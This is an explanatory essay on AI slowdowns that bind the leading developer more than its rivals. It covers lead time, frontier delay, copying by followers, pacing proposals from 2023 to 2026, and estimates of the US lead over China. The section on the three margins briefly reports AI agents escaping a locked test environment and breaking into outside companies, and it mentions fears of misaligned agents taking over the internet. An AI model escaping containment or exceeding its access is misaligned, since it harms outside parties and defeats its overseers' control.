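# AI slowdowns that bind the leading developer more than its rivals

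## Lead time, frontier delay and why uneven slowdowns are disputed

An *uneven slowdown* is a measure that slows some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) more than others. Most measures that a single company or government can take are uneven, because a company that pauses its work slows only itself, and a national law slows only the companies within that country's reach. These measures tend to slow the developers with the most advanced systems, or the developers most worried about such systems, while their rivals continue. People who agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about whether an uneven slowdown makes one less likely.

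### A leader six months ahead

The *leader* is the developer with the most capable AI at the time, and a *follower* is any developer behind it. Suppose there is one follower, whose best model can do today what the leader's could do six months ago, so the leader has a *lead* of six months. Without intervention, in month 24 the leader would build a system capable of causing a catastrophe, and in month 30 the follower would build its equal. Now suppose a new rule delays the leader by four months but doesn't bind the follower.

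The leader reaches the dangerous level in month 28, still before anyone else. The slowdown therefore produces four months of *frontier delay*, meaning that the first system with that capability anywhere appears four months later than it would have. It also shrinks the leader's lead over the follower from six months to two.

A harsher rule delays the leader by more than it delays the first dangerous system. If it sets the leader back nine months, the leader gets there in month 33, but the follower has already got there in month 30. The first dangerous system then arrives only six months later than it would have without the rule, and a different company builds it.

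That result assumes that the follower's speed has nothing to do with the leader's, which is doubtful. Followers read the leader's papers, hire its staff and copy its methods, and all such borrowed progress goes by the name of *diffusion*. When the leader slows, there is less to borrow. Write *L* for the lead, *s* for the months that the rule costs the leader, and *d* for the months that the follower loses because it has less to copy. Then

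frontier delay = the smaller of *s* and *L* + *d*

and the margin left to the leader is *L* + *d* − *s*, which is negative if the follower has overtaken it. With *d* at three months, the nine-month rule yields the full nine months of delay, and the two companies arrive level. For the same reason a follower six months behind may need more than six months to draw level with a leader that has stopped. That span is its *catch-up time*. The sum is crude (one follower, one dangerous level, a lead that would otherwise have held steady), but it shows how much hangs on *d*, which nobody can observe directly.

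### What a lead is for

Losing four months of lead matters because a developer that finds something alarming in a new system can use that time to test further, repair the fault or hold the system back without being overtaken. A developer with a rival two weeks behind does not have that time. Stein-Perlman (2023) makes this point in *How to think about slowing AI* using the term "alignment tax", which means the extra time and effort needed to make a system safe. A developer with more time is more likely to be able to do this extra work, and more likely to do it.

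Stein-Perlman also holds that some months are more valuable than others. The *late period*, which he calls "crunch time", covers the months in which AI systems are at or near the level that could cause a catastrophe. He expects alignment research to go better then, because researchers will have nearly dangerous systems to study. Governments may also find the risk easier to see. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, later made a similar point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, whereas researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how AI goes wrong. Amodei has an interest in defending his company's decision not to slow down in 2023, but the change he describes is real, since the models of 2026 can act coherently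 as agents and those of 2023 could not.

It is much less clear when the late period starts. In 2023 Stein-Perlman thought it had not started, and that people would see it coming about a year ahead from the models' capabilities. Commenters on his post replied that it had already begun, and asked what criteria would show this. One doubted that alignment research would become much more productive as dangerous systems drew near, which, if true, removes most of the reason to save time for later. Three years on, Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is a fear rather than a measurement, but if he is anywhere near right, there is little time left in which a slowdown would be too early.

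Most participants now call slowing down *pacing*, which means deliberately running frontier AI development below its greatest possible speed, without necessarily stopping. Amodei uses the word to mean that companies continue training but take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm this. Pacing differs from merely releasing models later. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes the two because capabilities inside companies grow as fast as before if the companies keep building at full speed and only hold finished models back from the public for longer tests.

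### Three margins

People arguing about "the lead" may mean any of three margins, and a slowdown measure that uses up one can leave the others unchanged.

One kind of lead is a company's margin over the next company in its own country. A company uses up this lead when it slows down alone, for instance by pausing a training run or holding back a model. The pressure at this level is commercial and immediate. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes how everyone may be safer if all labs slow down together, but any lab that slows down alone risks defeat.

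Another lead is the one that one country's companies have over another's, which in practice means the United States over China. A national law that binds all American developers equally does not change their order, but it reduces their joint lead over foreign developers. According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei argues that democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. This is the same calculation as in the two-company case, with *d* set to zero.

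Months may be the wrong unit for measuring the American lead. Judged by model release dates, the lead is about seven months, but Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real edge is in compute, the chips that train and run AI, of which the United States has about nine times as much as its rival. Anthropic, in a paper on the two countries' prospects for 2028, also calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models. A country that slows its research for half a year still owns its chips afterwards. Bauschard objects more fundamentally to treating the lead as a single thing. A country can lead in cyber offence, robotics, manufacturing or putting AI to use without leading in all of them, so a claim about "the lead" is of little use unless it specifies what one side could do to the other with it.

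Another margin is the lead that careful developers have over careless ones. It doesn't depend on which countries the developers are in, and the leading developer isn't necessarily a careful one. Voluntary restraint reduces this margin almost by definition, since only developers who care about the danger volunteer. An enforced safety standard can widen it, because careless developers have to change more before they comply.

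In 2023 it was easy to treat a lead for the top developer, for careful developers and for the United States as the same thing. Stein-Perlman wrote that the leading developers seemed "luckily safety-conscious" and also "luckily concentrated in America", so a rule that slowed the leader would slow a careful American company and help less careful ones elsewhere. He was right to call this luck. In July 2026 OpenAI, one of those leading developers, disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Amodei says that similar though less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company. Protecting the leader's lead helps safety only to the extent that the leader is careful, which now has to be argued rather than assumed.

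The table sets common kinds of measure against the margins they reduce.

| Measure | Developers it slows | Margin it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| One company pauses training | That company | Its lead over every rival, beginning with those at home |
| Leading companies in one country agree on limits | The companies in the agreement | Their joint lead over everyone outside it, at home and abroad |
| A national law or moratorium | All developers in that country | The country's lead over other countries |
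| A ceiling on capability or on compute | Whoever is closest to the ceiling | The leader's margin over any developer with room left beneath it |
| Restraint that only worried developers adopt | The careful ones | The margin of careful developers over careless ones |
| A global limit on speed, with verification | Every developer, if it holds | None, as long as nobody cheats |

Amodei's plan has three steps, each needing wider agreement than the last. Anthropic has committed to the first, which is to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. In the second, he wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, he wants governments to seek whatever global coordination they can verify.

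### The two positions

Those who would preserve the lead argue that a developer can use each month of it only once, so a careful leader should spend it when slowing down helps most. *Spending the lead* means moving slower than one could and accepting a smaller margin as a result. In the two-company example, a leader not bound by the rule can run at full speed to the edge of the dangerous level, stop there in month 24, and work until month 30 on the most informative systems yet built. Under the four-month rule, it reaches that edge in month 28 and has only two months. The follower builds dangerous AI in month 30 in either case, so the rule doesn't delay dangerous AI and takes four months of the late period from the leader. Critics therefore say that an early slowdown "burns" the lead. A harsher rule does more harm because the frontier passes to a developer who never accepted any restraint,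 and the careful company's good practices then protect nobody. After a temporary slowdown ends, developers may also rush to make up part of the lost ground, at a time when the systems are stronger and each month matters more.

Those who put frontier delay first do not believe that the leader would stop in month 24. A company with customers, investors and a rival six months behind may well use its lead to get further ahead, whereas a binding rule is certain to delay it by four months. They also think the danger lies in the machine itself, and that it matters little who builds it if nobody yet knows how to control it. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, contrasts two responses to the fear that someone will build a machine that seizes control of the world. One is to build another such machine sooner and hope that it is benign. The other is to try to prevent such machines from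 being built, at least while it is unclear how dangerous they are, which does not depend on any developer winning the race. Delay also helps everyone who is preparing, inside and outside the companies, while a lead helps only the developer that holds it. The lead may also shrink less than simple subtraction suggests, because the leader's progress speeds up its followers, so slowing the leader slows them too. ChinaTalk concludes on these grounds that the United States could slow down and keep more of its lead than most people expect. A reader's reply to *How to think about slowing AI* adds the political argument that a developer that gives up its own advantage credibly shows its concern, which may lead other companies and governments to take the danger seriously.

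### From the pause debate to pacing

The dispute took shape in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In September, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, held a debate on the idea. Stein-Perlman wrote his post for that debate, sorting possible slowdowns into good and bad largely by whom they bind and when. Nora Belrose opposed a pause in the same debate. Some of her critics defended a pause by a few countries as a stopgap on the way to international rules. In the comments on her post, *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Belrose answered that a global pause was highly unlikely, and that calling a measure a stopgap does not ensure that international rules will follow. She asked whether a pause in some countries would be worse than no pause if those rules never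 came.

Until the summer of 2026, this was an argument among people with no power to slow AI development. In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing. In July the AI Futures Project, a research group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed delaying superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Kokotajlo put the frontier-delay argument simply when he told Axios, for its *First look* (2026), that delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems. OpenAI's disclosure about its agents followed, and the company paused some of its own training.

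On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* (2026). Axios notes that the signatories acknowledged no single company could realistically slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure". By the next day the letter had 1,224 signatories and the endorsement of both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

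The US government's reply was about the country's lead over China. In September, Axios (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In his essay, published a few days later, Amodei agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, but argued that the United States should use its lead to slow down.

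## How slowing the leader spends its lead

Amodei's reply to Bessent raises the question of how far a leader can slow down without losing its lead. In a passage from his September essay quoted by Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, Amodei writes that if democracies slow by more than their lead, "unpaced" Chinese projects will pull ahead. That limit is exact only if followers are in fact unpaced, meaning they continue at full speed whatever the leader does.

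### The most delay a lead can buy

The same limit applies in the two-company example, where the leader is due in month 24 and the follower in month 30. As long as the leader's slowdown doesn't set the follower back, it delays the frontier by the length of the slowdown or by the six-month lead, whichever is shorter.

| Slowdown of the leader | Leader reaches the dangerous level | First dangerous system anywhere | Frontier delay | Who is ahead |
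|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 24 | Month 24 | None | Leader, by 6 months |
| 4 months | Month 28 | Month 28 | 4 months | Leader, by 2 months |
| 6 months | Month 30 | Month 30 | 6 months | Neither |
| 9 months | Month 33 | Month 30 | 6 months | Follower, by 3 months |
| 12 months | Month 36 | Month 30 | 6 months | Follower, by 6 months |

Each month of slowdown, up to six, delays the frontier by a month and shortens the leader's lead by a month. A longer slowdown sets the leader back further without delaying the frontier any more. This gives no reason to prefer a six-month slowdown to a twelve-month one if all that matters is when the frontier advances, but a strong reason if it matters which company gets there first.

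The race is closest when the slowdown equals the lead. A longer slowdown makes it less close again, because the follower then has a lead of its own, which it could use for safety work. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum used this point to question the claim that an American slowdown must leave everyone with less time for safety. The person who had made the claim agreed this was possible but thought it unlikely. It is also a lot to expect of the follower, which would have to use for safety a lead that it gained by not slowing down.

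A rule that slows the leader, instead of stopping it for a set number of months, uses up more of its lead the further off the danger is. Suppose a rule cuts the leader's speed by a quarter, and a follower outside the rule is six months behind. If the dangerous level is 12 months away at full speed, the leader loses four months but still gets there first, in month 16, and the follower arrives in month 18. If the level is 24 months away, the leader takes 32 months. The follower catches up in month 24 and reaches the dangerous level first, in month 30. Stein-Perlman's list of ways American regulation could fail includes the possibility that powerful AI might be far off, which would give developers outside the rule longer to catch up.

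The leader also has to guess the size of its lead. If the lead is equally likely to be three months or nine, a six-month slowdown delays the frontier by three months in the first case and six in the second, for an average of four and a half. The leader also has an even chance of losing its place. If it knew its lead was six months, the same slowdown would delay the frontier by the full six months. Real estimates vary by about this much. Based on release dates, Chinese developers are around seven months behind, and ChinaTalk adds two months because American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months before releasing them.

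A government that knew the exact size of its lead would still have to decide how much of it to keep. On a trip to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States should get further ahead of China first, so that it could be more comfortable with pacing. None of them had a clear answer when asked how far ahead would be enough. Qian infers from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", and attributes this to fears about China's talent, electricity and data that persist despite better benchmark results. If the required lead grows whenever the actual lead does, a country will never feel able to slow down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing down on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins".

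Amodei writes that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and if they used that time for alignment. He also says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If Chinese developers do not slow down, a slowdown confined to democracies would therefore gain at most a year, and gaining that much would use up the whole lead. Amodei also promises in his essay that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. If Chinese developers keep their pace, that can be true only in the sense that some of the lead would remain.

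Amodei can get his year or two only if something raises the limit. He wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible, partly by controlling chip exports to China. An agreement with China would do more, because Chinese developers would then be bound by the slowdown too. The limit would also rise without an agreement if Chinese developers slowed down because they lacked American work to copy.

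None of this rules out smaller steps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with what he describes as Amodei's later position, that the American advantage is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. That is consistent with the limit as long as the precautions delay the leader by only weeks or a few months.

### The margin of a single company

A company that slows down alone can delay the frontier only until its nearest rival catches up, and that rival is usually American. Suppose the leader's closest domestic competitor is two months behind and the best Chinese developer is eight months behind. The leader can delay the frontier by at most two months if it slows alone, or by up to eight if both American companies slow together. If two companies are tied for the lead, neither can delay the frontier by stopping alone, because the other will still advance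 it on schedule.

Real leads seem to be about this small. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, that no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that the delay would be extended if the safety work was not good enough by January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that "A six-week delay is very substantial". WPXI reports that he considers it substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few" means three, six weeks is half of that lead.

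Anthropic had lost ground through a delay before. In October Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*). Anthropic had already built Mythos, so holding it back lost the company customers and reputation and gave rivals time to release something as good, but it need not have slowed work on later models. Delaying pretraining does slow that work, and only that kind of delay can postpone a dangerous system.

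Amodei has reason to make these sacrifices sound large. Tech Trenches, a software engineer's blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in the prospectus it filed in October for its stock market listing. Because a false statement there would carry legal risk, the blog accepts that Anthropic did move something. Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher on the day of the news, but a group of stock indexes added the company that same day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors valued the six weeks.

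Small margins also limit measures meant to apply to everyone. The six-month pause proposed in the open letter of March 2023 covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. A critic of unilateral pauses later observed on the Effective Altruism Forum that the letter was nominally global but in practice applied only to the leading American lab. Even if that lab had complied, Chinese companies would have kept improving their chips and algorithms. Rivals below the threshold could have used the six months to approach it. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a survey of the 2023 forum debate, reports that the debate's organisers could not find anyone to argue for the six-month pause, and calls it a compromise so watered down that nobody, including the signatories, really supported it.

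A law can keep a slowdown from helping the leader's domestic rivals by binding them too. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has set itself a 14-day wait, during which it may still use the model for safety and security work. A law like the one Amodei wants would still reduce the country's lead with each generation of models. Over three generations, the waits would total six to nine months, which is as much as the whole lead on some estimates. The lead would shrink by less than that, because research that doesn't use the new model could continue during each wait.

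### Stein-Perlman's case for waiting

With only a few months to spend, a leader has to choose when to spend them. Stein-Perlman's 2023 post sets out the argument for spending them late. He judges a slowdown by its effect on four things:

- the time until someone deploys a *critical system*, meaning one powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe if it is misaligned, or to carry out a decisive protective act if it is aligned
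- the length of the late period, just before that happens
- how safety-minded the developers of critical systems are
- how readily developers coordinate instead of racing

A measure can improve one item on the list and damage another. For example, a company that slows down early delays critical systems but may leave a less careful developer to build them. Stein-Perlman applied the list to the slowdowns people were discussing in September 2023.

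| Scenario | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All dangerous AI slows equally, as if by magic | Great | Dangerous AI comes later and the late period is longer, at almost no cost |
| One careful leading company slows now, alone | Bad | The delay is slight, and the company drops out of the lead, so it can't slow the frontier later |
| All leading companies slow together now | Bad | Dangerous AI comes later, but the companies use up the lead that they need for slowing later |
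| All leading companies slow together in the late period | Great | Dangerous AI comes later and the late period is longer |
| Strong US regulation | Good | It prevents unsafe work within American reach, but does harm if developers elsewhere take over the frontier |
| A US moratorium now | Bad | A short one brings a slight delay and then faster progress, with more and less careful leading companies; under a long one, developers abroad eventually take over the frontier |
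| A strong global treaty | Great | It stops unsafe work everywhere, though progress could be faster and more widely spread if the treaty collapsed |

Stein-Perlman thinks the same agreement among the same companies would be bad if it started now but great if it started in the late period, because only companies that have saved their lead can hold back once they have a nearly critical system. He would like them to wait until the risk of inaction equals the risk of action. In the two-company example, the leader would keep working on its system as long as another month of work removes more danger than the approaching follower adds.

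Timing also largely explains the different verdicts on regulation and on a moratorium. He uses "strong regulation" mainly to mean oversight of large training runs, with a limit on computing power, tests during training, or both. If a model failed a test, the developer would have to stop until it could make the model safe. Such tests cause little delay while models are harmless and more once they become dangerous, so much of the delay comes late without anyone having to announce that the late period has begun. A moratorium causes the same delay each month however dangerous the models are.

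The verdicts are less general than they look in the table, because they ignore how long a slowdown lasts relative to the company's lead. Stein-Perlman says that a careful company makes itself irrelevant by slowing alone. That is true if a company with a six-month lead slows for nine months, but if it slows for six weeks, it is still ahead. He also notes that coordination now may make coordination later easier, but he does not count this in favour of the companies that slow together now. It deserves some weight, because rivals under more pressure than ever would have to reach the late agreement he calls great within months, and they would have a better chance of managing it if they had practised on a smaller one.

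Stein-Perlman's "now" referred to 2023. In his scheme, an agreement between the leading companies goes from bad to great when the late period starts, so anyone who uses his argument against a slowdown in 2026 has to show that the late period hasn't begun.

### When an early month is worth more than a saved one

Saving the lead makes sense only if the saved months are still there later and the leader then uses them well. A simple break-even calculation shows how good the odds of this have to be. None of these writers gives this calculation, and its numbers are invented for illustration.

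Take the worth of one month of slowing in the late period as 1. Let *w* be the worth of a month of slowing now on the same scale, so that *w* = 0.5 means that an early month does half as much good. Let *p* be the chance that a month saved today still exists in the late period and that the leader really spends it on safety. A month spent now is worth *w*, and a month saved is worth *p* on average, so early slowing wins when

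*w* > *p*

Suppose an early month of slowing is worth 0.3 of a late one (*w* = 0.3) and a saved month has a 70% chance of being spent on safety later (*p* = 0.7). Slowing for four months now is worth 1.2 late months, while saving those four months is worth 2.8, so the leader should wait. Now suppose *w* is 0.5, a saved month has a 75% chance of surviving, and the leader has a 40% chance of spending a surviving month on safety, which makes *p* 0.75 × 0.4, or 0.3. Slowing for four months now is worth 2 late months and saving them is worth 1.2, so the leader should slow down at once, even though it believes late months are twice as valuable.

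Several things could lower *p*. A rival could steal the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, and catch up almost immediately. A follower could find a better method and close the gap. Even if the lead lasts, customers and investors might push the company to use it for new products. The leader might also fail to notice that the late period has begun, and lose the months it had meant to use.

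The danger of theft is a reason to spend a little of the lead early, even if early months do nothing for alignment. Suppose a company has six months of lead and *p* is 0.5, so the lead is worth three late months. If the company spends a month and a half on security and this raises *p* to 0.7, the remaining four and a half months are worth 3.15 late months. Anthropic has named better protection of its weights as one purpose of its six-week delay, and on these numbers a delay of that length would leave a company slightly better off. If the security work raised *p* only to 0.6, the remaining lead would be worth 2.7 late months, and the company would have done better not to delay.

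The months a leader saves could also grow, because if its models speed up its own research and its followers have nothing as good, its lead may be longer by the time it needs it. The research group METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers credited much of the gain to help from AI itself, WPXI reports. But this growth comes from letting AI build better AI, which Amodei gives as a main reason why the frontier needs pacing. He wants a legal speed limit to stop that process from running fully by itself.

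People disagree about *w* at least as much. Amodei puts it near zero for 2023, when he thinks nobody could have said what to do with the extra time, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post put it close to 1 even then, because researchers studying the inner workings of models were still examining systems the size of GPT-2, several generations old. They already had more to examine than they could handle and didn't need newer models. If *w* is 1, saving a month for later is never the better choice as long as there is any chance of losing it. Another commenter thought better models might teach researchers more about AI systems' goals, but doubted that the models could do the hardest alignment work, since people who lack the expertise can't tell which of their assistants are competent and honest.

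The gold-mine argument was first made in 2023 against early slowing, but in 2026 it supports slowing early. If current models already show most of what can go wrong, *w* has risen a great deal in those three years, and saving the lead is justified only at a higher *p* than before.

Late months probably differ in value, though the break-even treats them as equal. If the most urgent repairs come first, the six months of a lead might be worth 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With *p* at 0.7, the third saved month is worth 0.42 and the fourth 0.28. A leader for whom each early month is worth 0.3 should therefore save three months and spend the other three now. But short delays may achieve little, and only a long unbroken stretch may help much. The leader would then do better to use its months in one stretch. Writers on pauses disagree about which pattern is right, and nobody has data that would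 settle it.

Early slowing is more attractive when followers depend on the leader. If the follower loses half a month for every month that the leader slows, an early month of slowing reduces the lead by only half a month, and early slowing is the better choice when *w* is greater than half of *p*. A leader that saves its lead has to keep advancing, which speeds up everyone behind it. Amodei (2026) admits this about his own company's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

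### Faster progress after a pause ends

A temporary pause may delay dangerous AI by less than its own length. If developers stop training large models for six months, factories still make chips, builders still finish data centres, and researchers still come up with ideas. When the pause ends, developers can train much larger models than the ones they postponed, and progress is faster than usual until they have used up the backlog of hardware and ideas.

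In the two-company example, the late period is the last six months' worth of progress before the dangerous level. Without a pause, the leader passes through it between months 18 and 24. Suppose instead that a law pauses the leader from month 12 to month 18, and that the leader then moves at one and a half times its normal speed. Its remaining 12 months' worth of progress takes eight months, so it reaches the dangerous level in month 26, two months later than it would have without the pause. The late period now runs from month 22 to month 26 and lasts four months instead of six. If late months are the valuable ones, the pause has made things worse despite the delay.

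The damage depends on when the burst of speed ends. If the leader returns to normal speed in month 22, just as the late period starts, it reaches the dangerous level in month 28. The pause then delays that level by four months, and the late period still lasts its full six months. A pause well before the leader reaches the dangerous level is therefore less likely to shorten the late period than one that ends shortly before.

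The size of the burst depends on what people expect during the pause, because chipmakers and data-centre builders invest for the demand they foresee. If they know that training will resume in six months, they have little reason to cut back, and the backlog is as large as it can be. Some of that investment won't happen if nobody knows when the pause will end. Defenders of a long pause say that a proper one would also halt growth in computing power and the search for better algorithms, and would end only with broad agreement that it was safe to continue. This would leave a much smaller backlog but need far more enforcement than a ban on large training runs.

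Some of the burst would have come in 2023 even without a pause. In April of that year, Stein-Perlman estimated that the final training run for a leading language model cost about $40 million, while the largest technology companies were worth around a trillion dollars each. These companies could already have spent much more on training, though he doubted that spending a billion dollars on one run was as simple as deciding to.

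Critics of early pauses often say both that a pause uses up the lead and that progress rebounds afterwards. These objections partly offset each other, because a stronger rebound restores more of the lead but leaves less of the delay. In the example, the follower catches up in month 18, when the leader's pause ends. The leader then progresses quickly, regains the lead, and reaches the dangerous level in month 26, four months before the follower. A leader can recover this way only if it still has its chips and staff when the pause ends, and if its rivals have not meanwhile attracted the money and researchers it would need.

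## How much followers slow down when the leader does

A follower that relies on the leader for any of its progress slows when the leader does. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, adopt American methods and buy training material that American companies used first, so a slower American frontier would leave them with less new work to draw on. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares them to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

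If that is right, the American lead should be measured by how large it would be if American companies slowed down, not by how large it is now, as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training material and espionage. A slowdown would reduce some of that help, but not all of it.

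### What followers take from the leader

ChinaTalk calls this help "drafting", after cyclists who ride close behind another rider to face less wind. In distillation, the best-documented kind, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, records its answers and, if possible, its reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them.

Distillation takes little compute compared with the leader's methods. The leader has no better model to copy, so it relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training rewards the attempts that succeed. American companies now use more than half of their compute on such methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A developer that distils gets the solutions without having to search for them. Hindustan Times reports that when DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model,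 the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Matching a frontier model takes far more data, but Anthropic found that five Chinese companies had gathered more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

Rivals can use a leader's published methods without copying its models' outputs. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives this example and adds that the borrowing goes both ways. DeepSeek built small versions of its R1 model on Meta's openly released Llama, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's techniques.

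A follower can also learn just from seeing that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, and said little about how it had built the model. Researchers had long suspected that such reasoning would help, and o1 confirmed it. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which reasons in the same way. Gains in efficiency spread similarly, because a follower can adopt a cheaper training method once the leader has shown that it is worth using.

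Waiting also lowers the price of training material. Leading companies pay a premium for the newest specialised datasets and *environments*, which are practice tasks in which a model acts and receives a score. Months later, the vendors often sell the same products more widely and for much less. In a hypothetical example from ChinaTalk, one of two identical companies waits, pays a tenth of the price and gets the same training results. Chinese companies still buy such material because China's own industry for it is at a very early stage, according to Qian.

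Few researchers seem to leave American institutions for Chinese ones. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian adds that Chinese companies pay about an eighth of what American ones do and give researchers less compute for experiments. But counting people may understate how much knowledge moves this way, since one well-placed researcher can carry a method that took hundreds of people to develop.

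A slowdown does less to stop theft than to stop the other ways followers gain from the leader's work. Arbel and Tokson know of at least one breach in which someone stole proprietary data from a major AI company, and they think others may have gone unnoticed. If the leader pauses, thieves can still steal its model weights, and they have longer to try.

Chinese companies also keep getting American chips when American developers slow down. By the end of 2027, about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute will come from American chips, according to the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but they rent most of them in foreign data centres. The chips are a large part of what Chinese AI gets from the United States, but their supply doesn't depend on how quickly American companies train their next models. It should therefore not count towards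 *d*, the months that a follower loses because it has less to copy.

### The American lead at the end of 2026

The most careful measure of the lead is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining results from many tests into a single score. Every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven months on average.

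Epoch measures the gap on a given day by taking the best Chinese model's score and finding how long ago the best American model last scored the same or worse, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. It does this for every day with data for both countries. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

The data behind this average end in December 2025, so it describes the past three years better than the end of 2026. More recent estimates are similar. The technology site Tom's Hardware, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cites an Epoch report that put GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months.

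Another comparison from Epoch AI gives a smaller gap. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is close to a comparison of the two countries. But the same models were eight points behind on the index, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's rate since September 2024 (14 points a year, by Epoch AI's calculation). The two measures can differ over a few months because the frontier moves in jumps.

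Epoch's method understates the lead because it uses public release dates, which don't count the months an American company keeps a finished model to itself. Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to account for this, which puts the true gap at about nine months.

Test scores may also overstate followers' capabilities. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind, and that GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than the American models it competes with. Z.ai had placed its previous model, GLM-5.2, between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

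Bloomberg Intelligence found a narrower gap. In October it reported that the best Chinese model scored only 3% below its American rivals, compared with 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The 3% figure comes from LiveBench, where DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. A percentage difference in scores doesn't translate into months, and a test can't show much of the difference between two models that both score near the top. On the Artificial Analysis index, which also combines many tests, the best American model scored 65 in late November and the best Chinese model scored 47.

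A fair estimate of the publicly visible lead is six or seven months, and the real lead is probably longer. These estimates don't measure how much of the follower's speed comes from the leader.

### How far behind China would be on its own

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, has made the most detailed attempt to estimate how much followers slow down when the leader does. It starts with compute, of which the leading American companies have about 16 times as much as the leading Chinese ones, even counting the chips that the Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP estimates that an advantage of this size has usually brought a lead of about 13 months.

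The lead is that short because each further step in capability takes several times the compute of the step before. The lead therefore grows by a fixed amount each time the compute doubles. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so on IFP's figures each doubling adds three and a quarter months to the lead.

Next, IFP estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of the 13 months through distillation. This is worth two doublings, or, as 80,000 Hours describes it, four times as many chips. The remaining 6.5 months is very close to the gap that Epoch measured.

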